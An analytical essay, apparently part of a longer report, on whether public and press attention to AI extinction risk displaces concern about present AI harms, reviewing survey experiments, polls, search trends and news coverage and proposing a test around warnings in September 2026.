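The best survey evidence comes from three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them publicly before seeing the results.

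Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. There were three kinds of question:

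- Capability: how likely is it that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem?
- Likelihood: how likely is the outcome within the next ten years?
- Impact: how significant would the outcome be if it happened?

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that this question mixes up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in Study 2 and asked all three questions in Study 3.

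Participants who read the headlines about extinction rated AI's capability to cause existential harm slightly higher than the control group did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, it was 0.31 points.

The same headlines had these effects on ratings of present harms:

| Question about present harms | Study | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | P | Adjusted P |
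| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | +0.05 to +0.31 | below 0.005 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | +0.03 to +0.69 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
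| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Readers can calculate rough 95% intervals from the article's effects and P values. For impact in Study 3, the effect is 0.11 and the P value is 0.45, which puts the estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.11 / 0.755, or about 0.146, and the interval is 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146. Where the article gives P as 0.00, the intervals above assume 0.005, which makes them as wide as they could be.

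Six of the seven effects are positive, but the rated impact of present harms in Study 2 fell by 0.42 points. This is the largest effect in the table, and the impact question is the closest of the three to measuring how much respondents think a harm matters. One plausible explanation is contrast, since a biased credit score may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

Study 3 did not replicate the fall. It had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 0.41 points (2.8 standard errors), so it was a fair test of an effect as big as the one in Study 2. But the two results differ by 0.53 points (about 2.5 standard errors). Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 90 pairs of studies, so differences between the studies may explain it. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while all of those in Study 3 were American. Participants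 in Study 2 also rated only one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. The control group in Study 3 therefore read more about existential risk in the questionnaire, which could have weakened any contrast between the groups.

A reader with no reason to prefer either study can average them, which gives a drop of about 0.15 points, with an interval from −0.35 to +0.06. Allowing the true effect to differ between the studies leaves the average almost unchanged but widens the interval to about −0.67 to +0.37. So the evidence on impact is mixed, as Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge in the text, and weaker than their article's title suggests.

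Their correction for multiple tests also favours the title. Someone who runs 27 tests, as they did in Study 2, should expect one or two false alarms at the 5 per cent level, so they adjusted the P values upwards. This is good practice for a researcher who wants to claim an effect. For a researcher who wants to claim that there is no effect, it lowers the bar. The drop in Study 2 was clearly significant before the adjustment and just missed significance after it. With the strictest common correction for the 24 hypotheses of Study 3, the smallest detectable drop in impact would have risen from 0.41 points to about 0.57. (Hoes and Gilardi used something milder.)

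An equivalence test suits their claim better. The 90 per cent interval for impact in Study 3 runs from about −0.13 to +0.35, so that study, taken alone, rules out a drop of 0.15 points or more. Displacement is relative to the change in beliefs about extinction, however, and five headlines moved those beliefs only slightly, so even a drop that sounds negligible on a scale from 1 to 10 could matter. The ten-point capability question is the only one for which the article gives both effects on that scale. Dividing the effect on present harms (0.14) by the effect on extinction (0.31) gives a coefficient of about +0.45. Using the lower end of the interval for present harms (−0.11) instead gives about −0.35, even without allowing for uncertainty in the 0.31. The five-point version of the question gives stronger evidence against displacement, with a coefficient of about +0.48 and a lower end just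 above zero.

These positive coefficients may reflect how powerful people think AI is more than how much they care. A person who has just read that AI could destroy civilisation might well conclude that it could also produce a convincing deepfake. None of the three questions measures how worried participants are, or what they think anyone should do about the harm.

Hoes and Gilardi also stress that participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. That ranking doesn't show whether the headlines lowered concern about present harms. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which suggests that a ten-point scale is too blunt to record how bad people think an outcome would be.

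### Trade-offs and repeated exposure

The studies measured 19 outcomes, and some of those outside the article's main analysis test trade-offs more directly. Participants in Study 1 ranked risks by impact, rated the importance of other issues facing society, and could support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Study 2 added a ranking by likelihood and questions about support for AI policies. The article reports no coefficients for these outcomes, but Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data and code in a public archive.

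The rankings are the least useful of these, because one risk can rise only if another falls. Policy support is more informative, provided that participants could back as many policies as they liked. A fall in support for rules on biased hiring tools would then be evidence for the critics' view. The question about other social issues is relevant to the claim in *Noema* that concern about extinction from AI takes attention from climate change and pandemics.

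A more basic limitation of the experiments is that Hoes and Gilardi chose what everyone read, so nobody in the extinction group skipped an article about a present harm, such as facial recognition, to read the headlines. Critics mostly fear that kind of replacement. The experiments can show whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, but not whether it leaves them less time to read about those harms.

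The experiments also measure the effect of a single exposure, a few minutes afterwards. By February 2024, most participants had probably been hearing about AI and extinction for nearly a year. If that news had already lowered their concern about present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and five more headlines might have had little further effect.

Other writers disagree about how much the result shows. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that Hoes checked the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms, and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, takes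 the result as evidence against a simple version of the claim about individuals. It leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation, which seems right.

### Repeated polls

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If warnings like these displace worry about present harms, polls from before and after them might show it, but only if the pollster asked the same question both times.

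Small changes in wording make an enormous difference. Between June and October 2026, the share of Americans who took extinction from AI seriously was 27, 33, 63 or 73 per cent, depending on the poll:

- 27 per cent of registered voters thought it likely, in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).
- 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of it, in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).
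- 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could wipe out human society, in a Politico poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.
- 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Someone comparing the first figure, from early June, with the last, from late September, would conclude that fear of extinction had nearly tripled.

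Comparing results from the same pollster can also be misleading when the questions differ. In June 2025, 43 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March 2026, reports 41 per cent, but that question was about "a technology", not AI. In March, 80 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they were concerned about AI in general. The 73 per cent in September does not show a decline, because that question was about human survival.

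A poll question can be ambiguous even when its wording stays the same. When a pollster asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will end the human race, some may answer based on how likely they think it is, and others based on how bad it would be.

YouGov has the longest run of identical questions on both concerns. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* gives YouGov's figure for concern about extinction as 36 per cent in late 2024. YouGov (2025) reported 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June. Over the same three months, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent. The shares very concerned about dependence on technology, loss of creativity and fewer face-to-face conversations also rose by five points each. Workers' concern about losing their own jobs or hours to AI hardly moved, and was 35 per cent in both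 July 2023 and June 2025.

Defenders of work on existential risk would welcome these figures, but a common cause would produce the same pattern. The figures are also imprecise. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, so if the March poll was similar, the change between them has a margin of nearly six. The rise in concern about extinction is barely significant, and none of the five-point rises is significant on its own. Two polls of this size have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about eight points. Concern about extinction rose by only six, so even if that rise had fully displaced concern about another risk, the polls would probably have missed the fall.

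Polls from around September 2026 show little change in concern about present harms. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The poll had 1,277 respondents, so that rise could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac University found that 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, down from 55 per cent in March.

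A flat line does not rule out displacement, because concern had been rising. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that Quinnipiac's figure of 55 per cent in March was 11 points higher than the previous April. If the figure had kept rising by about a point a month, it would have reached about 61 per cent by late September. The eight-point shortfall could be read as displacement, but two polls are a poor basis for a trend, and nothing in them shows that the rise would have continued.

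Other polls confirm that worry about AI's everyday effects was growing before the warnings. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025 and 75 per cent before that, though this is a forecast rather than a present harm. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The article appeared on 15 September, so the interviews probably took place too early to reflect the warnings.

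Comparing political groups allows a rough difference-in-differences test. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and 2026 the share concerned about extinction rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and slipped from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. If that concern displaced worry about present harms, worry about present harms should have grown more slowly among liberals than among conservatives.

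The nearest available measure is an AP-NORC question about AI's effects on the environment. In September 2025, about half of Democrats and a third of Republicans were extremely or very concerned, according to Newsmax's *AP-NORC Poll* (2025). A year later, Common Dreams reported that about two thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were. Concern rose by about 17 points among Democrats and 7 among Republicans. Dividing the 10-point difference between these increases by the 20-point difference for extinction gives a coefficient of about +0.5.

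That number is unreliable because liberals and Democrats are different groups and the two pairs of polls cover different periods. Donald Trump has also dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, which gives Democrats a partisan reason to worry more about everything related to AI. Still, the group whose fear of extinction grew most shows no sign of having lost interest in data centres' use of power and water.

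### Ratings and forced choices

When people rate each risk separately, all the ratings can rise together, but when they have to choose between risks, one can gain only if another loses. Two polls from September 2026 show the difference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about the two dangers separately. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. Quinnipiac University made people choose, and 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Someone who saw only the Quinnipiac question might think that two thirds of the country was not worried about rogue AI. The question's categories are also a poor match for the argument about distraction, since humans could use AI to cause extinction.

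Experts' priorities also change with the type of question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of AI risks and to pick the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the picks but 20th by severity. Part of the gap may be due to who answered, because experts rated only the risks they specialised in but could pick from all 24.

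Ratings are better for detecting a change in worry, for the reason given above. Forced choices are better for finding out what people treat as a priority, and few people choose AI. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

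So only about 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. AI made the top two for about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) and about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a major issue.

This limits how much AI could have displaced other subjects. Each voter could name two issues, so AI accounted for at most 3 per cent of the answers. Even if all of those answers had been about extinction and had replaced answers about climate change or nuclear war, the loss would have been small. The poll can't show whether concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms within that 3 per cent, because it counted AI as a single issue.

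The poll predates the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings, and AI may have become more important to voters since. But at the end of October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

Some campaigners have reached a similar conclusion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the threat to their own lives. They say that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, a claim they tested by showing messages to 1,063 people. If they are right, extinction competes less strongly for public attention than its critics suppose. However, their evidence is about what people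 say after reading a message, which is also the main limitation of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

### Searches and followers

Grunewald's 2023 analysis, which Swoboda and colleagues cited, is the main attempt to measure what people looked for unprompted. It uses Google searches from January 2022 onwards and covers 14 topics: four concerns, five well-known researchers and campaigners on present harms, and five organisations.

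Grunewald assumed a simple causal model in which general interest in AI affects interest in existential risk and in each of the 14 topics. Interest in existential risk may also affect interest in the topics. Grunewald also assumed that the other influences on each of these are independent of one another. Under those assumptions, adjusting for general interest in AI is enough to isolate the effect of interest in existential risk.

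The estimates are in standard deviations. These are six of them, with the change in searches between the months after ChatGPT's release and the period after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023:

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after spring 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
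| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

The other eight intervals all include zero. Grunewald concluded that interest in existential risk had not reduced interest in present harms, with copyright as a possible exception. But the interval for "AI ethics", the term on the list that comes closest to naming the whole field, is also entirely below zero.

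The last column gives the simple before-and-after comparison, which has the opposite sign from the model's estimate for four of these topics. Searches for copyright and AI ethics rose a lot after spring 2023, but according to the model they would have risen more without the interest in existential risk. Searches for Bender fell slightly, although the model's estimated benefit is largest for her.

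The model's reliability depends mostly on how well it accounts for general interest in AI, the common cause. Searches for AI measure that interest imperfectly, so the estimates are probably too high. If so, the many estimates near zero could conceal real displacement, the negative ones would understate it, and the positive ones for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League might be spurious.

The adjustment may also remove a real benefit, if news about extinction led people to look up AI and then AI ethics. Grunewald admits that the model leaves out some common causes and calls the evidence weak.

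The two negative results also have problems. As Grunewald notes, people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because it is measured in standard deviations rather than searches. Suppose that weekly searches typically vary by 10,000 for copyright and by 2,000 for existential risk. An effect of −0.3 would then mean that 2,000 extra searches about existential risk removed 3,000 about copyright, a displacement coefficient of −1.5. That is hard to believe, and would suggest that something else was affecting searches for copyright. The problem with the "AI ethics" result is that some people may have started to type "AI safety" instead while looking for the same things.

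Grunewald also found that campaigners on present harms gained Twitter (now X) followers at least as fast during and after spring 2023 as before. Meredith Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers at about the time existential risk was in the news. This is evidence against the idea that the public stopped listening to these campaigners. But all three were prominent in the argument about extinction, and someone who followed Whittaker after reading her "ghost story" remark may be more interested in that argument than in surveillance. ChatGPT would also have brought new followers to almost anyone who wrote about AI.

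Attention can also move in the other direction. *From paperclips to bombs* analysed posts on LessWrong, an online forum where existential risk from AI has long been a central subject. Discussion there shifted towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and a little further after GPT-4. Most contributors wrote about the full range of risks, so the change did not come from one camp replacing another. The shift shows that a new product can draw attention to present harms even among people who worry most about extinction. But it is a relative shift in one unusual community, and doesn't show that the community wrote less about extinction than it otherwise would have.

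### A stronger test

Interviewing the same people twice would make the polls more precise. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Comparing the two full samples gives an 11.8-point rise in opposition to new data centres in people's own area (interval 6.9 to 16.6). Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones gives a rise of 12.5 points (interval 9.0 to 16.1). The gain in precision is equivalent to nearly doubling the sample.

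The Center did not ask about extinction. If it had, and concern had risen by six points as it did in YouGov's polls, the panel could have detected displacement only if the coefficient was about 0.85 or more. A good test would need either many more people or a much larger rise in concern about extinction. Following the same people over time would not remove the common cause either, since a bad experience with AI may make someone more worried about everything it does.

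A researcher could compare daily searches for specific harms, such as deepfakes or facial recognition, in the four days after Coxon's resignation with their earlier trend. Narrow terms like these are better than "copyright" or "AI ethics", which are too broad or may have changed in meaning.

A researcher could test the effects of months of exposure by sending a weekly newsletter about extinction to a random half of a few thousand volunteers, sending the other half one about gardening, and recording, with their permission, what both groups read online. Suppose that after three months the first group has spent 20 more minutes per person than the second reading about extinction, including the newsletter, and three fewer minutes reading about present harms. The coefficient would be −3/20, or −0.15. Unlike the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, these volunteers would have been free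 to stop reading about other topics.

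## Testing for displacement in press coverage

Until late 2024, at least, existential risk made up a small part of the news about AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, existential risk ranked fifth of six categories:

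| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Hate speech, child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

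The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can report several kinds of effect. None of the other five categories matches present harms. The societal category, for example, includes articles predicting that AI will take jobs as well as articles about actual layoffs.

The ranking is also less reliable than it looks. Allaham and colleagues started with 12 categories and kept the six that OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which did most of the labelling, was best at finding. Two of the researchers had labelled 1,060 effects by hand, 38 of them as existential. GPT-4o found 36 of those 38, but a quarter of the effects it labelled existential were something else. If its error rates were the same across the whole sample, the true share of existential effects is nearer 5.7 per cent than 7.2. The prompt printed in the appendix defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently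 because someone copied the entry above it, but GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name instead.

### What the share can show

Allaham and colleagues say their results fit earlier research that found little evidence of the press succumbing to doomsday rhetoric. They may be right, but their results don't show whether coverage of existential risk displaced other coverage. The 7.2 per cent comes to about 1,180 articles. If each had displaced one article about present harms, a displacement coefficient of −1, these outlets would have lost 1,180 articles about present harms in 34 months. The small share therefore limits the total loss but doesn't determine the coefficient. Many of those articles may have appeared in spring 2023, when the loss could have been severe for a few weeks. The published figures pool all 34 months, so they can't show whether coverage of present harms dipped then.

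A growing share for existential risk wouldn't prove displacement either, because the extra articles could have replaced AI news that wasn't about negative effects. About 62 per cent of the 42,853 articles reported no negative effect. Suppose newspapers have a fixed amount of space for AI, and each extra article about extinction replaces another AI article at random. It would replace one about some other negative effect about 36 per cent of the time, which gives a coefficient of about −0.36. The coefficient for present harms alone would be closer to zero, since some of the articles about other negative effects are forecasts.

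*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) then compared six countries and, within the United States, outlets with different politics. It uses the MIT risk domains, which have no separate category for existential risk. The nearest domain, on AI safety failures and limitations, appeared in 20.0 per cent of the American articles about negative effects. But within that domain, left-leaning outlets ran stories on topics such as how easily people get round ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control.

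Counting articles about discrimination raises a similar problem. Discrimination appeared in 36.1 per cent of the articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-leaning ones, but the right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives. One of their examples was Google's Gemini model depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. A critic who worries that coverage of extinction takes attention from racial bias in mortgage decisions would not want to count those articles as coverage of the present harms they had in mind. Any test should therefore group outlets by their politics and report specific harms separately.

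### Missing articles and front pages

Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 26 per cent of the links they had selected in their first study, and only 17.5 per cent in their second. Most of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. It is hard to tell which way this skews the mix of coverage, because newspapers with paywalls may do more of the slow investigative work that uncovers present harms, but they also employ columnists who write about extinction.

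For a study of change over time, dead links are a bigger problem than paywalls. Older links are more likely to have stopped working, so a researcher who collects several years of articles at once will find a larger share of the recent ones on every subject. Coverage of existential risk and present harms would appear to rise together, which looks like complementarity. Collecting articles within days of publication avoids this problem, and licensed newspaper databases include many paywalled articles.

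Syndicated articles cause a different kind of error. For example, a Fox News article about the September warnings also appeared on a Maryland radio station's website. Researchers should count both copies to measure what audiences could read, but only one to measure how reporters spent their time.

A count of articles also doesn't measure prominence. A technology site can publish ten more articles about AI without dropping any, but a front page or a half-hour newscast has limited space. Displacement could therefore be strong on front pages and absent from the full archive. Suppose that over one week a group of newspapers runs 30 more front-page stories about extinction and nine fewer about present harms, a coefficient of −0.3. In their full output, they run 300 more articles about extinction and 30 more about present harms, a coefficient of +0.1. A critic could correctly cite the first figure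 as evidence of displacement, and a defender could correctly cite the second as evidence against it. The front-page figure probably matters more for what the general public notices, and the full count for what specialists and campaigners can find.

### How the Olympics displace disasters

The best evidence that news stories crowd each other out comes from Eisensee and Strömberg's 2007 study of 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They give the example of two storms in India. The first killed 250 people when there was little other news. American television networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American aid. A year later, a similar storm killed 278 people on the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the second storm, and its victims got no American government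 relief.

To check whether this was a general pattern, Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news in two ways. They used the dates of the Olympics and "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical evening newscast gives to its top three stories. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the three oldest networks spent an average of 16 and a half minutes on their top three stories, all of them about Simpson.

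The networks covered only about 10 per cent of the disasters. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly half its usual level, and the chance of American relief fell by about 6 points. When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes than usual over the 40 days after a disaster, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee* cites the study's finding that a disaster needed six times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief when news pressure was highest as when it was lowest.

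These are good estimates because the timing of the Olympics doesn't depend on when disasters happen. The results also held when Eisensee and Strömberg controlled for how many people each disaster had killed or affected.

Disasters lost about half their usual chance of coverage during the Olympics, but the displacement per Olympic story was tiny. The sample has about 0.41 disasters a day. Including disasters just before the Games, which also lost later coverage, the figures imply that each day of the Olympics pushed about 0.04 disasters out of the news. The networks ran 3.6 Olympic stories a day, so they dropped roughly one disaster for every 90 Olympic stories. Even if each of those disasters would have had several stories, the coefficient is only a few hundredths below zero.

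Both figures are right, and the same thing could happen with AI. Suppose evening newscasts normally give present harms from AI 20 seconds a night, and extinction then gets four minutes. If present harms disappear completely, the coefficient is −20/240, or about −0.08. It can't go any lower, because coverage of present harms can't fall below zero. Yet a critic who said that talk of extinction had driven biased algorithms off the evening news would be right. When coverage of one subject surges and the other subject normally gets little, researchers should therefore report the percentage lost as well as the coefficient.

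Lost coverage can also have consequences. For borderline newsworthy disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a news story raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. For the average disaster the effect was probably no more than 16 points, since a huge earthquake gets relief and a small landslide doesn't, whether or not they make the news.

### Concerns that share a topic

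Extinction and biased hiring tools are more closely related than the Olympics and floods, because both are about AI. Eisensee and Strömberg have one result that is closer to this case. A disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered another of the same type, on a different continent, in the previous three days. They had expected that the networks might instead tire of disasters. They caution that the earlier coverage may not be the cause, because the networks may have been more interested in disasters that week.

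The Swedish media researcher Monika Djerf-Pierre found both patterns in two 2012 studies of environmental news. One covered 30 years of television news and found that economic and war news crowded out environmental news during crises. The other compared the attention given to different environmental problems in every environmental story on Swedish public television's main news programme from 1961 to 2010. Heavy coverage of one problem went with heavier coverage of the others, and Djerf-Pierre concluded that a surge of interest in one generates attention to the rest.

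The second study is strong evidence against a fixed quota for environmental news. If the programme had given environmental news the same number of minutes each year, more time for one problem would have meant less for the others. The study is weaker evidence that coverage of one problem increased coverage of another, because a general rise in environmental concern could have increased coverage of them all. It also covers only one programme in one country.

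These results suggest that subjects compete mainly with unrelated subjects and may help related ones. This favours the defenders of work on existential risk if newsrooms treat AI as a single subject, but they often don't. An education reporter is likely to cover a ban on AI in classrooms, and a local reporter a dispute over a data centre, while a technology reporter covers warnings about extinction. Stories handled by different desks have less opportunity to displace or help each other, so both effects should be strongest for harms that technology reporters also cover, such as deepfakes and facial recognition.

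### A test on September 2026

The warnings that began with Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 give researchers an unusually large rise in coverage of existential risk to study. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) makes a claim about volume in its title. Bonilla (2026) makes a claim about prominence in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the press. He described AI as the "consensus top story" on the three networks' evening newscasts of 14 September. Neither claim is a count, and Lennard gave no figures when she called the warnings a distraction that same day. Nobody appears to have published daily counts for both concerns, so the test below is still to be done.

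It needs several kinds of outlet, each with its own estimate:

- The evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC, measured in minutes.
- The front pages of national newspapers, measured in stories.
- The full output of about 40 general newspapers, including paywalled ones and a mix of political leanings.
- Specialist technology sites.
- Local newspapers, because they report on data centres.

Human coders would label all coverage of AI from 1 June to 31 October, using separate labels for existential risk (A) and present harms (B). A keyword search would do this badly. It would put CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) under both concerns, because the article describes ways AI could end humanity and also mentions cyberattacks, surveillance and research on a mosquito-borne virus. But those last three are examples of misuse that Anthropic said it had blocked, so mentioning them is not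 in itself a report of harm that AI has caused.

The 99 days before the resignation provide the forecast for B:

B(t) = a + b × t + day of the week + f × P(t) + c × After(t) + error

P is the pressure from other news, which researchers could measure as the minutes that newscasts give to their top three non-AI stories. AI stories are left out because including them would control for part of the effect under study. Stories on other subjects may still get shorter when AI leads the programme, so it is also worth running the equation without P. Dividing c by the jump in A gives the coefficient.

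The first window should be 8 to 11 September, before the executives called for a slower pace. A second window, running to the end of October, would cover the whole episode. Editors can hold an investigation for two weeks and then publish it, so a shortfall in the first window may only reflect a delay.

### What else happened that month

Interest in AI was already high. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in and an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, had made the public readier to listen. If he is right, people would also have been readier to listen to stories about present harms. The AI companies were also making news. Mediafax's *Cât de real este riscul ca inteligența artificială să distrugă omenirea* mentions OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical"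 level of ability in cybersecurity, and an Anthropic report on what its models could do in military intelligence and weapons development.

Present harms were also in the news around the time of the resignation. Lennard links to a 1 September article about New York's ban on AI in classrooms. If the ban raised coverage of present harms just before the resignation, that coverage would have fallen afterwards anyway. The forecast would then be too high, and the fall would look like displacement. Repeating the analysis without articles about schools would show how much this affects the result.

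The American midterm campaign also picked up that week, as the resignation came the day after Labor Day, the traditional start of the autumn campaign. Campaign news could have reduced coverage of both AI concerns. The National Memo's *How Top Fox News Propagandists Are Covering 2026 Senate Races* (2026) describes how the watchdog Media Matters counted mentions of Senate candidates on three Fox News programmes from 8 September to 12 October. Media Matters found 627 but missed some because the hosts used first names or insulting nicknames. The count is a useful model for a small study, though a study about AI would have to catch every way a host might refer to extinction.

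The timing may not have been accidental. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises an investigation by the news site Pirate Wires, which reported that a communications firm had tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. Coxon had told Fox News that he had not worked with third parties on his campaign. If he or the firm chose a week when reporters would have room for the story, they would also have had more room for stories about present harms, which would bias the estimate towards complementarity.

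Politics makes the counts from 14 September onward harder to interpret. In one of his posts dismissing the warnings, President Trump attacked both people who warn of AI destroying the world and people who object to data centres. According to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, hosts on Fox News and elsewhere followed his lead. An article about that post could mention both concerns because Trump did, even if neither concern affected the other.

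These events also make coverage of AI companies' finances unsuitable as a comparison series. It would normally help to track general interest in AI, but AI stocks fell during the warnings and Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, so the warnings affected that coverage. Coverage of medical research that doesn't involve AI is a safer comparison. A second series, on technology harms unrelated to AI, such as ordinary data breaches, would show whether coverage of extinction risk took space from technology reporting in general.

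### Reading the results

| Pattern in the counts | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| B falls below its forecast, mainly at outlets where A rose most, and medical research holds steady | Displacement |
| B and medical research both fall | Extinction or the election squeezed everything |
| B falls, then exceeds its forecast by as much | Editors postponed stories |
| B exceeds its forecast, mainly where A rose most, including harms with no fresh news of their own | Complementarity |
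| B exceeds its forecast just as much where A hardly rose | A common cause |
| B stays close to its forecast, within a margin set beforehand | Neither |
| B stays close to its forecast, but the interval is wide | The test can't tell |

Comparing outlets is important because they all faced the same election and product releases. The comparison can still mislead, since an editor who likes AI stories may run more of every kind. One remedy is to sort outlets by how often they mentioned extinction in 2025, before these events.

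The test's ability to detect displacement depends mostly on how much coverage of A jumps. Suppose the 40 newspapers normally publish 60 articles a day about present harms, with a standard deviation of 12 after the adjustments. Over four days, the standard error of the shortfall is about 26 articles, including the uncertainty in the trend, so the smallest detectable loss is about 73 articles. If the newspapers published 300 more articles than usual about existential risk over the same four days, the smallest detectable coefficient would be about 0.24. With only 100 more, it would be 0.73. The real figures are somewhat higher because bursts of coverage last for several days, and running the test on placebo dates from earlier in the summer would show how much higher.

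## Testing for displacement in philanthropic funding

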